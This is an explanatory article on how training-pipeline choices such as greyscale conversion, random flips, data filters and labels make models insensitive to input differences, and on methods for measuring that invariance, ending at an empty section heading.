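# Auditing the invariances that a training pipeline installs in a model

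## What an invariance is and how a training pipeline can create one

A model is invariant to a change in its input when its output stays the same after the change. For example, a model that receives only greyscale images cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one of equal brightness. The usual conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value, which *transform_rgb_to_grayscale*, a documentation page for an image-processing library, gives as L = 0.2989R + 0.5870G + 0.1140B. A pure red of 255 comes out at 76.2 and a pure green of 130 at 76.3, and both round to 76. The model therefore receives the same value for both lamps, and no training can teach it to distinguish them by colour. It may still learn to identify the red lamp by its position at the top of the signal, but this fails when an image shows one lamp close up or the signal hangs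 sideways.

Somebody chose greyscale, perhaps to save memory or because an earlier project used it. Probably nobody decided that the model should be unable to distinguish traffic lights by colour. Developers make many such choices when they collect and filter data, preprocess it (apply a fixed conversion to every input, in training and in use), augment it (train on altered copies of examples while keeping the original labels), pick a training objective and later fine-tune the model. These steps make up the training pipeline, and any of them can make a model insensitive to differences that no one considered.

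### Exact and approximate invariance

A model f is invariant to a change t, such as mirroring an image, when f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. The model is sensitive to t when applying t to the input changes the output.

The definition depends on what counts as the output. It can be the final answer, the probabilities behind the answer, or a representation, which is the list of numbers that an encoder computes from an input for other systems to use. If a classifier drops from 90% "cat" to 60% "cat" when the picture darkens, its answer is invariant but its probabilities are not. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that if the first stage of a model is exactly invariant to a set of changes, the whole model is too. The whole model can also be invariant when the first stage is not, because a later stage can discard a difference that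 the first stage kept.

Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so a practical definition sets a bound: d(f(t(x)), f(x)) ≤ ε for every x in a set S, where d measures the distance between outputs and ε is the largest difference that still counts as no change. A claim of invariance means little without d, ε and S. For example, a model can be invariant to brightness on daylight photographs but not on night ones. Kvinge and colleagues average the deviation over a stated data distribution instead of bounding it, since a user may care only about inputs the model will actually receive. This average can be small even if the transformation changes the output a lot for a few inputs.

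Invariance alone doesn't make a model good. A model that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly invariant, and Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks that have learned invariance.

### Relevant and nuisance changes

Whether an invariance does harm depends on whether the change it covers alters the correct answer. To decide this, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, use an "oracle", which is a human judge or some other source of correct answers. A change is relevant ("semantic" in their terms) if the oracle's answers for x and t(x) differ, and a nuisance if they are the same. A model can fail by responding to a nuisance change or by not responding to a relevant one. An invariance to a relevant change is a blind spot, and Jacobsen and colleagues call inputs that exploit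 one "invariance-based adversarial examples".

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance statistically, as any variable n that affects the input but carries no information about the answer y. In symbols, I(y;n) = 0, where I, the mutual information, measures how much information one variable carries about another. This definition usually agrees with the oracle's, but the two can differ. For example, the task might be to judge whether a car is turning the way an arrow sign orders. If cars and arrows point left and right equally often and independently, the arrow's direction alone carries no information about the answer, so it counts as a nuisance under the statistical definition. Yet reversing the arrow in any one photograph reverses the correct answer. The oracle's definition is safer for checking behaviour because it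 applies input by input.

The same invariance can help on one task and hurt on another, because the correct answer depends on the task. *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (LeCun, 2011) reported 98.97% accuracy on traffic signs with colour images, and then a record 99.17% with greyscale images and a larger network. Because the network changed too, the gain can't be attributed to greyscale, but losing colour clearly did little damage, presumably because shape and symbol convey most of a sign's meaning. The same conversion would badly hurt a model that has to read traffic lights. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) gives flowers and ripening fruit as further cases where colour matters, and *Feature Dropout* (2022) adds bird species.

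Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but mirroring a left-turn sign makes it a right-turn sign. This is why *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) warns against flipping such images. A sign recogniser can ignore colour, but it must be able to tell a sign from its mirror image.

### Five routes to an invariance

Preprocessing is the most direct way to create an invariance, because it deletes information before the input reaches the model. Converting an image to greyscale removes hue, and shrinking a scanned prescription to a small square can erase a decimal point. The resulting invariance is exact from the first training step, because the model does not have to learn it.

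Architecture can have the same effect inside the network. A ReLU, one of the most common building blocks, turns every negative number into zero, so −1 and −3 become identical. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small block of numbers and discards its position within the block. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute a network's accumulated invariance to steps like these. However, a design's reputation is an uncertain guide to its invariances. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) reports that an untrained vision transformer was less affected by shifts in an object's position than an untrained convolutional network was. Convolutional networks are known for tolerating such shifts, and vision transformers lack their built-in bias toward doing so.

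With augmentation, the model learns the invariance from examples. If each image and its mirror image appear in training under one label, the model does best by giving both the same label. When the mirror image should have a different label, the developer has added mislabeled examples to the training set. *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of traffic-sign recognition, reports that adding flipped copies cut average accuracy by more than 6.5% and made the model confuse "no stopping" with "no parking" more often.

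A data filter, meaning a rule or classifier that removes examples or parts of them, may create an invariance by removing the text that would teach a model a distinction. Suppose a filter drops every document about overdoses. In the remaining text, the number of tablets in a sentence hardly ever affects what comes next, so a language model might learn to give the same reply about two tablets as about twenty. It might still learn the distinction elsewhere, because the filter doesn't teach it that the number is irrelevant. Bouchacourt and colleagues did not study filters, but in the image classifiers they tested, the training data were the main source of invariance, and standard augmentation only added to it. Since filters change the training data, this is some reason to think they could create invariances too.

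Labels and rewards create invariances when they are the same for different inputs. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) notes that a dataset may label breeds of dog that differ in colour simply as "dog". The training objective then doesn't require the model to distinguish them. Similarly, a reward that depends only on the final figure of a calculation gives sound reasoning and a lucky guess the same score. Cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, favours high probability on the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that it gives the model no incentive to use every feature that bears on the label, so a few highly predictive ones may be enough.

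Achille and Soatto put a number on how far this can go. Let z be a representation that keeps everything the input x reveals about the label y. Then, for any nuisance n,

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the information about the input that the representation retains beyond what the task needs. Narrow layers and noise during training reduce this excess, so information about nuisances has to shrink too. What counts as a nuisance depends on the label y. If coat colours are equally common in cats and dogs, an encoder trained only to separate cats from dogs can discard coat colour without losing accuracy. The encoder will then perform worse if someone later uses it to sort breeds.

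### Destroyed information and unused information

Blind spots that look the same from outside can have different causes. In the greyscale case, preprocessing removes the colour information. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from an input can contain more information about the answer than the input did, so neither a bigger model nor better labels can recover the colour. An auditor can test for this by running two inputs through the preprocessing and checking whether they come out identical. Fixing it requires changing the preprocessing and usually retraining the model. Similarly, if a frozen encoder discards a detail, no system that relies on its output can recover that detail.

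In other cases the information reaches the model but has no effect on the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about images, using pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the correct answer, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and kept its old answer for 131 of the edited versions. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a small classifier applied to a middle layer put more than 50% probability on the correct count.

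In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that the question concerned, then selected samples on which one model's answer barely changed. On these samples, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a frozen model's representations) could tell blurred images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy across six models, against 50% for guessing. The models' top output token changed in only 2–11% of cases, partly because of how the samples were selected. Detecting a blur is also easier than answering the question. The edited ostriches are better evidence of a blind spot, because the edits changed the correct answer.

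A successful probe shows that a representation contains certain information, but *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that this is not evidence that the model uses it. The paper proposes removing the information from the representation and checking whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, discusses this approach alongside activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses what the copied part contains. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

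Getting a model to use information it already has is often easier than restoring information that was lost. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on edited pairs, its accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Fine-tuning could not teach a model to tell the two grey lamps apart, because the information that distinguishes them is gone.

### How an invariance arrives silently

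The changes made to training images are often a software library's defaults. Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO object detectors, ships training software that by default mirrors half of all images left to right and shifts their hue, saturation and brightness. If the separate Albumentations package is installed, the software also applies blur, greyscale and contrast changes, each with a probability of 1%, and no setting in the default configuration file turns them off. The effect is probably small at that rate, but two engineers with identical configuration files can train on different data. Roboflow's RF-DETR library flips images horizontally with a probability of 50% if the user leaves out the augmentation setting. The random crop in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps between 8% and 100% of the image's area unless the user sets another range.

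These defaults are public, but people usually don't write down how they affect a particular model, for instance that a detector may confuse left with right. Ultralytics' lesson for users, *use augmentation carefully*, recommends disabling hue shifts when colour defines a class and writing a one-line justification for every changed setting. This is good advice, but users who follow it don't have to justify the defaults they leave unchanged.

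Average accuracy may not expose the problem either. If 2% of test images depend on a distinction that the model cannot make, and it guesses half of them correctly, its score falls by one percentage point, a drop that few teams would investigate. *SIGMA* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault with an effect of about this size in its own system, which uses the written editing instruction to help locate the edited region of a picture. The training process had mirrored pictures without changing words such as "left" and "right" in the instructions. Such words occurred in 5.7% of samples. After the researchers stopped mirroring those samples and retrained the system, its average score rose from 77.35% to 78.66% on one collection and from 72.05% to 72.62% on another.

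If the test set passed through the same filter as the training data, the cases that would reveal an invariance are missing from both. A benchmark may also give full credit for answers that do not depend on the detail in question. Zhou and colleagues tested this on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, by blurring the images until outlines disappeared. About half of the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90% of those were counted as correct.

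### Ignorance and misleading cues

A model with a blind spot for colour gives the same answer to amber and red lights, even if it can recite the traffic code. A model that is only ignorant of what a flashing amber light means may still respond differently to the two colours and be wrong about amber, and more facts would help it. A single wrong answer cannot distinguish a blind spot from ignorance, but a paired test can, because it compares the outputs for two inputs that differ in one controlled respect.

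A model that relies on a misleading cue has the opposite fault: it is sensitive to a nuisance change. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines image encoders that respond to traces of the camera that took a picture, which should have no bearing on what the picture shows. The two faults can occur together. The model that gives a three-legged ostrich two legs relies on what ostriches normally look like, so the extra leg does not change its output.

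Removing an unwanted sensitivity can create an unwanted invariance. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, training an image classifier with a combination of colour shifts, blurring and greyscale conversion greatly reduced its sensitivity to camera traces. The same combination also pushes a model towards ignoring colour, which could be a problem if someone later wants to use the model to identify birds.

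## Augmentation becomes a default, from the 1990s to 2021

In the early 1990s, researchers who wanted a network to ignore some change in its input specified that change and built it into training. By 2020, random cropping was so routine that Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) applied it even to their "clean baseline" models in *Affinity and Diversity*. They trained these models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

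### Symmetries chosen on purpose

A handwritten 3 is still a 3 when it leans slightly or sits a little to the left. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues wanted to give a digit recogniser this knowledge. One existing method was to augment the training set with distorted copies of its images, but they saw two drawbacks. Someone has to choose how strong the distortions are and how many copies to make, and the network learns little from copies that closely resemble the originals.

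Their alternative uses derivatives. Rotating an image by a tiny angle, subtracting the original, and dividing by the angle gives a "tangent vector", the direction in which the pixel values move as the rotation begins. The training loss then includes the square of the rate at which the network's output changes along that direction. As this rate approaches zero, the output becomes invariant to small rotations. Shifts and stretches need their own tangent vectors, so a developer has to list every invariance that the method will encourage, except combinations of those already listed.

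On a toy problem, a curve with three flat stretches, tangent prop gave stable results after 1,300 passes through the training data, while training on distorted copies took 8,000. Simard and colleagues also pointed out that stronger distortions would not close this gap, because the right answer stays the same only under small distortions.

### Why altered copies produce invariance

Distorted copies became the standard method anyway. They have much the same effect as the tangent penalty, and a short calculation shows why. Let f be a model that outputs a number, y the target, and t a random alteration of the input x. Write f̄(x) for the average of f(t(x)) over the alterations. For squared loss,

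E[(f(t(x)) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var[f(t(x))],

where the expectation and the variance run over the alterations. To derive this, split f(t(x)) − y into f(t(x)) − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − y, then square the sum. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. For example, suppose the target is 1 and the model outputs 0.9 for an image and 0.5 for its altered copy. The average loss is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. The averaged prediction, 0.7, has a loss of 0.09, and the variance is the remaining 0.04.

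Training on altered copies therefore penalises the variance of the predictions across copies, and zero variance means the model is invariant to the alteration on that image. The variance term doesn't contain y, so it penalises a difference between outputs even when the alteration has changed the correct answer.

*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to other smooth convex losses. To a first approximation, augmentation trains the model on the averaged features of the copies, and the next term is a variance penalty. For logistic regression, as for squared loss, this penalty doesn't depend on the labels.

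*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) provides some evidence that the penalty matters in practice. It compares ordinary augmentation, which averages the losses over copies, with a variant that averages the predictions and then computes one loss. In the squared-loss formula, the variant would keep the first term and drop the variance. Ordinary augmentation generalised better, and the paper conjectures that this is because it makes predictions on individual copies more invariant. Adding an explicit penalty for non-invariance removed the difference between the two methods.

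Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) had analysed a simple alteration, adding small random noise to every input. If the noise has variance η², the variance of the predictions near x is about η² times the squared slope of f. Training with noise is then equivalent to training without noise but with a penalty on steep slopes. A term with second derivatives also appears, but Bishop showed that, to this order of approximation, it vanishes at the minimum if the model is flexible enough.

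A straight line shows the size of the effect. Let f(x) = wx, where x and y have mean zero, x has variance 1, and the covariance of x and y is 1. Without noise, the expected loss is

w² − 2w + Var(y),

which is smallest at w = 1. Noise of variance 1 adds a penalty of w², so the loss becomes

2w² − 2w + Var(y),

which is smallest at w = 0.5. Bishop's argument needs small noise in general, but the result is exact here because a straight line has no curvature. The relation between x and y hasn't changed, and yet the model now responds half as strongly to x. With noise of variance 9 the slope would fall to 0.1.

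Leen's *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* linked Bishop's result to tangent prop. Training on transformed copies is equivalent to training on the originals with an added penalty. One part of the penalty is the average squared difference between the model's outputs for the original and transformed inputs. The other part measures how this difference correlates with the model's error on the original, and it vanishes if the model is already invariant or predicts the average target exactly. For small transformations and a flexible enough model, only the tangent prop penalty remains, with a weight equal to the variance of the distortions. A developer who widens a rotation range in a configuration file therefore also increases the weight of this penalty. The equivalence to tangent prop breaks down for large distortions.

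Leen's derivation requires the targets to stay the same when the inputs are transformed. A developer who turns on an augmentation assumes this too, usually without checking it for each class.

The penalty acts only on the images used in training, so it doesn't guarantee invariance on other images. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) cites earlier work in which models trained with extensive shifting and rescaling still reacted to one-pixel changes in images unlike the training data. The paper argues that augmentation also changes which features are easy for a network to learn. If most cows in a training set face right, the network may learn to recognise right-facing cows but only memorise the few that face left. Random flips balance the two, so the network learns both, but it may remain sensitive to mirroring in pictures without cows.

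### From a choice to a default

According to Dao and colleagues, nearly every leading image-recognition system used augmentation by 2018. They add that practitioners usually applied it "in an ad-hoc manner", drawing the strength of each crop or flip from hand-tuned ranges. Some researchers automated the choice with methods such as AutoAugment, which used reinforcement learning to search for the combination of alterations that gave the best accuracy on held-out images. The search took a great deal of computation. Neither approach required anyone to check whether each alteration preserved the correct answer for each class.

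Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe two rules of thumb that people used to choose alterations, which were to keep altered images close to real ones and to make them as varied as possible. To test these rules, they defined "affinity" as the change in accuracy when a model trained on clean images is tested on altered ones, and "diversity" as the final training loss of a model trained with the alteration. They tried 204 alterations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 223 on ImageNet. The best alterations had both high affinity and high diversity, and neither measure alone predicted success. Realism was not essential. On CIFAR-10, rotating half of the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, yet it raised test accuracy by more than two points.

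This is good evidence that augmentation helps average accuracy, which is presumably why crops and flips became defaults. But the same defaults may not suit another dataset. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mention that cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, is useful on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. An ImageNet developer who tries cutout will probably notice that accuracy hasn't improved, but a default that harms only a few classes is much harder to notice.

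### Two arrow signs and a random flip

Suppose a developer trains a traffic-sign classifier with random horizontal flips. The software mirrors each image with 50% probability and leaves its label unchanged. Left-arrow and right-arrow signs are equally common and are exact mirror images. The photographs contain nothing, such as lettering, that would distinguish the two signs or reveal a flip.

A training picture of a left arrow may then be either an unflipped photograph of a left-arrow sign, labelled "left", or a flipped photograph of a right-arrow sign, labelled "right". The two are equally likely, so half of the training pictures of left arrows have the wrong label. The same is true of right arrows.

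If the model assigns probability p to "left" for such a picture, its expected cross-entropy loss is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. No model can average a lower loss on new pictures produced this way, although a large network might get a lower loss on its training set by memorising individual photographs.

The variance decomposition gives the same answer. Use squared loss, with a target of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and let a and b be the outputs for a left arrow and a right arrow. Every sign appears both ways round, so its averaged prediction is m = (a + b)/2 whichever sign it is. The average loss is

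½[(m − 1)² + m²] + (a − b)²/4.

The first part depends only on m and is smallest at m = ½. The second part is the variance penalty. Any difference between a and b increases this penalty without reducing the first part, so the best model has a = b = ½ and cannot tell the signs apart.

If arrow signs make up 2% of the data, guessing on them lowers overall accuracy by only one point and raises the average loss by 0.02 × 0.69, or about 0.014. Affinity would also be a weak warning. A perfect model trained without flips would fail only on the flipped half of the arrow signs, so random flips would have an affinity of −1 point if they did no other damage. That is a small drop compared with the one from the useful rotations on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the arrow signs alone would be 50%, which would reveal the problem.

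The outcome depends on the assumed flip rate and the assumed ratio of left-arrow to right-arrow signs. If the software flipped only 10% of images, 90% of left-arrow pictures would still have the correct label, and the model would be less confident but still choose the right answer. Only the usual rate of 50% removes the distinction completely. At that rate, if left-arrow signs were three times as common as right-arrow signs, the best model would give "left" a probability of 75% for both. It would classify 75% of arrow signs correctly and lose only half a point of overall accuracy, but it would get every right-arrow sign wrong.

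The pixels still show the arrow's direction, so the developer can fix this blind spot by retraining, either with flips turned off or with the two labels swapped whenever the software flips an arrow sign.

### How much of the invariance comes from augmentation

Bouchacourt and colleagues tested on ImageNet and found that training data matter more than augmentation to a model's invariances. This suggests that, at least for ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet, an auditor should not start with the augmentation settings or expect to find most of the invariances there.

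The study compared a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, with a vision transformer. It examined trained and untrained versions of each to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. It also compared training with and without the standard augmentation, a random resized crop plus horizontal flips. The crop cuts out a random part of the image and enlarges it to a fixed size. With PyTorch's default range, an object's area can grow by a factor of up to 12.5.

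To measure invariance, they took each network's representation just before its final layer and computed

(b − d)/b,

where d is the cosine distance between the representations of an image and its altered version, and b is the typical distance between two unrelated images. A score of 1 means that the alteration had no effect. A score of 0 means that it moved the representation as far as swapping in a different photograph would. They repeated the measurement at increasing strengths of each alteration.

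Training made both networks more invariant to shifts in position and to changes in appearance such as colour and brightness. It reduced their invariance to rotation and shear, and left their average invariance to zooming in roughly unchanged. Augmentation contributed little to these changes. It slightly increased invariance to shifts, barely affected invariance to scale, and had mixed effects on the other alterations. The weak effect on scale is surprising, since the crop changes the scale of almost every training image.

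A separate experiment on accuracy also suggested that position was important. ResNet18 classified 63.5% of validation images correctly without augmentation and 70.1% with the full random resized crop. Shifting images by up to 30%, with no change of scale, gave 69.1%. Shifts may help even a convolutional network this much because an untrained ResNet18 is equivariant to them, not invariant. When the object moves, the representation changes in a predictable way, and the network still has to learn to ignore that change.

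If augmentation supplies so little of the invariance, the rest must come from somewhere else, and Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for it in how photographs of the same class differ. They took two images with the same label, altered one, and checked whether its representation moved closer to the other's. If rotating one picture of velvet brings its representation closer to another's, then pictures of velvet vary in orientation. They used a ResNet18 trained without augmentation so that augmentation could not influence the result.

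No single alteration increased similarity across all classes. The best one had an effect of 0.02%, indistinguishable from zero. Choosing the best alteration separately for each class raised similarity by 3.4% on average. Of the top alterations, 78% changed appearance and only 22% changed geometry, although the standard crop and flip are both geometric. Rotation was the best alteration for velvet, wool and other textiles, which have no natural upright orientation.

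Training had made the networks more invariant to the alterations that matched real variation within classes. This supports the explanation that a network learns to ignore differences among images that share a label. For example, ImageNet contains bright and dark photographs of the same kind of object under one label, so a network learns to ignore brightness without augmentation. Most objects appear upright, so it has no comparable reason to ignore rotation.

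The finding has limits that matter for an audit. Comparing trained with untrained networks measures the combined effect of the images, their labels and the training objective. The paper's appendices describe training without augmentation only for ResNet18, so the conclusion about augmentation is less certain for the vision transformer. The list of alterations in the similarity search also omits mirroring, even though the standard augmentation included flips. Finally, the results are averages that hide differences between classes, and the crop lowered accuracy for about 12% of classes.

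Despite this result, an auditor can't safely ignore augmentation. In the arrow-sign example, a model trained on the original data would have learned to tell left from right, and the flip alone removed the distinction. But the experiment suggests that most of a model's invariances would remain if augmentation were turned off, and that an auditor who reads only the augmentation settings will miss them.

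### Learning the extent of an augmentation

A hand-picked augmentation range can be wrong, so Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) introduced Augerino, a method for learning the range from the data, in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*. Their motivating example is the digit 6, which a recogniser should still classify as a 6 when it is tilted, but only until it starts to look like a 9.

For rotation, Augerino draws an angle uniformly between −θ and θ, rotates the image by that angle and passes it to the network. It writes the angle as θε, where ε is a random number between −1 and 1, so that training can compute how the loss depends on θ and adjust θ along with the network's weights. The full version learns six ranges together, covering shifts, rotation, scaling and shear. At test time, it averages the network's predictions over several altered copies of the image.

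The ordinary training loss gives no reason to widen the range, because a network can fit the training images just as well without any rotation. Augerino therefore adds a reward for width and minimises

average loss on altered images − λ‖θ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the reward. As long as the rotations don't change the correct answer, the average loss stays almost flat and the reward pushes θ up. Once rotated 6s begin to resemble 9s, the loss rises sharply and θ stops growing. The reward is essential to methods of this kind. When Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022), in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*, removed it from a related system, the learned rotation range shrank to zero.

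In controlled tests, Augerino learned the right range of rotations. One dataset contained drawings of two video-game characters, each within 45 degrees of upright or upside down, and the label depended on both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees whether the initial range was too wide or too narrow. When the task was to predict how far a photograph of a face had been rotated, so that any added rotation would make the answer wrong, the range shrank to 0.003 radians.

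Its results on standard tasks were good but not always better than those of hand-picked augmentation. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for a common fixed set of alterations and 90.6% for none. When it used one altered copy per training image instead of four, it scored 92.2%, slightly below the fixed set. On a task of predicting an energy level of small molecules, it did almost as well as the rotations and shifts a chemist would choose.

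Benton and colleagues found that the value of λ hardly mattered, but later tests contradict this. In *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) trained Augerino on handwritten digits rotated within a limited range. It had difficulty learning the right partial invariance at the values of λ they tried. It also failed when they described the range by its reciprocal, because rewarding a larger number then favoured a narrower range. Their own method scores each range by how probable it makes the training data, averaged over possible network weights. This favours useful constraints without a separate reward, but it took about ten times as much computing in their measurements.

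Augerino was less successful on ImageNet. When Bouchacourt and colleagues let it learn only shifts, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 67.2% at the best value of λ, but the horizontal range grew until it hit the limit they had set. When they let it learn shifts and scaling together, it learned only horizontal shifts and did worse than before. They too found that λ strongly affected the result.

Even when Augerino works as intended, it finds the widest range that doesn't noticeably increase the training loss. That range is right only if the training labels include the distinctions that too wide a range would erase, and enough examples depend on them. With dog photographs without breed labels, a version of Augerino that learns colour changes could widen them until breeds become indistinguishable, because the loss would not rise. Rare classes create a similar problem. In the arrow-sign data, confusing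 left with right raises the average loss by only 0.014, and a modest reward for width could outweigh that if someone extended the method to flips.

The original method also applies the same range to every image. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* describes a method that instead learns a separate range for each class. A classifier could then learn that rotation is harmless for a picture of velvet but not for a 6, provided the training labels distinguish classes that need different ranges.

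## Measuring a model's response to a known change, from 2009

Augmentation settings show which changes a developer encouraged a model to ignore, but an auditor has to measure the finished model to find out whether it does ignore them. If the change is known in advance, such as a rotation or a reworded question, the auditor can apply it to many inputs and compare the model's outputs before and after. Deciding how small a difference must be to count as none is harder, because the scale of a network's internal numbers is arbitrary.

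### Firing rates and normalised variance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured single units, the individual numbers that a network computes in its layers. They gave each unit a threshold that its value exceeded on 1% of random inputs, and counted the unit as firing whenever it passed the threshold. They then took the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, altered them slightly, and recorded how often it still fired. The score is

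S = L/G,

where L is the firing rate on the altered copies and G is the firing rate on random inputs. With G at 1%, a unit that fires on every altered copy scores 100. A unit that fires at everything has L = 1 and G = 1, so it scores only 1 even though it is perfectly invariant.

For some of the alterations, Goodfellow and colleagues filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second and treated the five frames before and after a given frame as its altered copies. This let them test changes that are hard to produce by editing a still picture, such as turning an object in depth. In a network designed to tolerate small shifts, the score for such turns rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In plainer networks, extra layers helped much less, and the deeper layers were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to rotation. Routine training settings had a larger effect.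 Penalties on large weights and frequent firing raised the score of a single-layer network from 25.9 to as much as 32.4.

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that nothing justifies the 1% figure and that firing thresholds have limited value for modern networks. Their alternative is normalised variance,

NV = TV/SV.

TV is the variance of a unit's value across the transformed copies of one input, averaged over inputs. SV is the variance across different inputs under the same transformation, averaged over transformations. Suppose a unit gives these values for two images under three rotations:

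| | 0° | 90° | 180° | Variance across rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Image B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance across images | 8 | 24.5 | 24.5 | |

Each variance is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the number of values. For image A the deviations are −1, 0 and 1, so the variance is 2/2 = 1. Averaging gives TV = 1 and SV = (8 + 24.5 + 24.5)/3 = 19, so NV is 1/19, or about 0.05. The unit's value depends much more on which image it receives than on how the image is rotated. If the values were 1, 5, 9 for image A and 2, 6, 10 for image B, NV would be 16/0.5 = 32, and the unit's value would depend mostly on rotation.

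Quiroga and colleagues treat values below 1 as approximate invariance, but only relative to the variety in the chosen inputs. A unit whose output never changes gives 0/0, so they set its score to 1 to keep dead units from being counted as invariant.

### Deviation in whole models

Some models should be equivariant instead of invariant. When a photograph rotates, for example, the box that an object detector draws should rotate with it. Kvinge and colleagues cover this case and invariance with one formula:

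E(f,G) = (1/(|D||G|)) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x)).

Here D is a set of inputs, G a set of transformations and m a distance between outputs. For the detector, f̂(x) is the output for the original image, so the formula compares the box for the rotated image with the original image's box after rotation. For invariance, g leaves outputs unchanged and f̂(x) is the average output over all transformed copies of x, so the formula gives the average distance of the copies' outputs from their mean.

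When the output is a representation, Kvinge and colleagues also divide by the average distance between the representations of different inputs. Otherwise, multiplying a representation by ten and dividing by ten in the next layer would make the deviation ten times as large without changing the model's answers. In the table above, the values are on average 0.67 from their image's mean, and the values for the two unrotated images are 4 apart, so the deviation is about 0.17. Normalised variance was 0.05 for the same numbers, so an auditor can't compare scores from different measures.

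In one of their experiments, they trained four kinds of network to classify ships in overhead images, which have no natural orientation. Half of the networks started from random weights and half from weights pretrained on ImageNet, where most objects stand upright. After the same training on ships, the networks that started from random weights had representations more invariant to rotation. The pretrained networks became slightly more invariant during training but did not catch up, although they tended to be slightly more accurate. The difference in invariance was less clear in the final probabilities. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model can therefore end up with sensitivities and invariances that come from data they did not choose.

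Kvinge and colleagues tested whether learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar data. They trained networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits and then measured rotation invariance on noisy digits, other handwritten characters and greyscale photographs. Even on this data, the trained networks' representations were more invariant than those of untrained networks, so some of the invariance carried over. Untrained networks can still look more invariant than trained ones in their final probabilities, probably because they hardly respond to any input.

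The formula requires a known set of transformations with a particular mathematical structure, which rotations have but background changes do not. Finding invariances that nobody has identified requires other tools, such as model metamers. A metamer is an input built to produce the same internal activations as another input, though the two may look quite different.

### The Lie derivative for very small changes

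An auditor who tests rotation has to decide how far to rotate. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this decision by measuring how fast the output changes as the rotation begins. If t_θ(x) is the input rotated by an angle θ, the Lie derivative for invariance is

Lf(x) = d/dθ f(t_θ(x)) at θ = 0.

If a probability falls from 0.80 to 0.79 when the image turns by a tenth of a degree, its derivative with respect to the angle is about −0.1 per degree. When the output should rotate with the image, the calculation turns it back by the same angle before taking the derivative. The "local equivariance error" is the squared length of the derivative, averaged over a dataset and divided by the number of outputs. For invariance, this is essentially the tangent prop penalty, now used to examine finished models.

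The chain rule splits the derivative into a contribution from each layer. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a layer's grid turns into a false coarse pattern. Aliasing disturbs the output when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel, so tests that shift images by whole pixels miss it.

They measured 410 image classifiers. More accurate models tended to have lower errors, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers. This agrees with Bouchacourt and colleagues' finding, based on two models, that architecture is a poor guide to invariance. In one comparison, a newer training recipe reduced the error about as much as an architectural change designed to do so. The recipe relied heavily on Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and have no obvious connection to shifts.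 A developer could adopt such a recipe for its accuracy and unintentionally change the model's invariances.

The derivative gives little information about how a network responds to large changes. A network may hardly react to a one-degree turn and still fail at 90 degrees. The derivative can't measure the response to mirroring at all, because no series of small rotations or shifts turns a left arrow into its mirror image. For the arrow signs discussed earlier, an auditor would have to compare the network's outputs for the two versions directly.

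### Right answers from separate features

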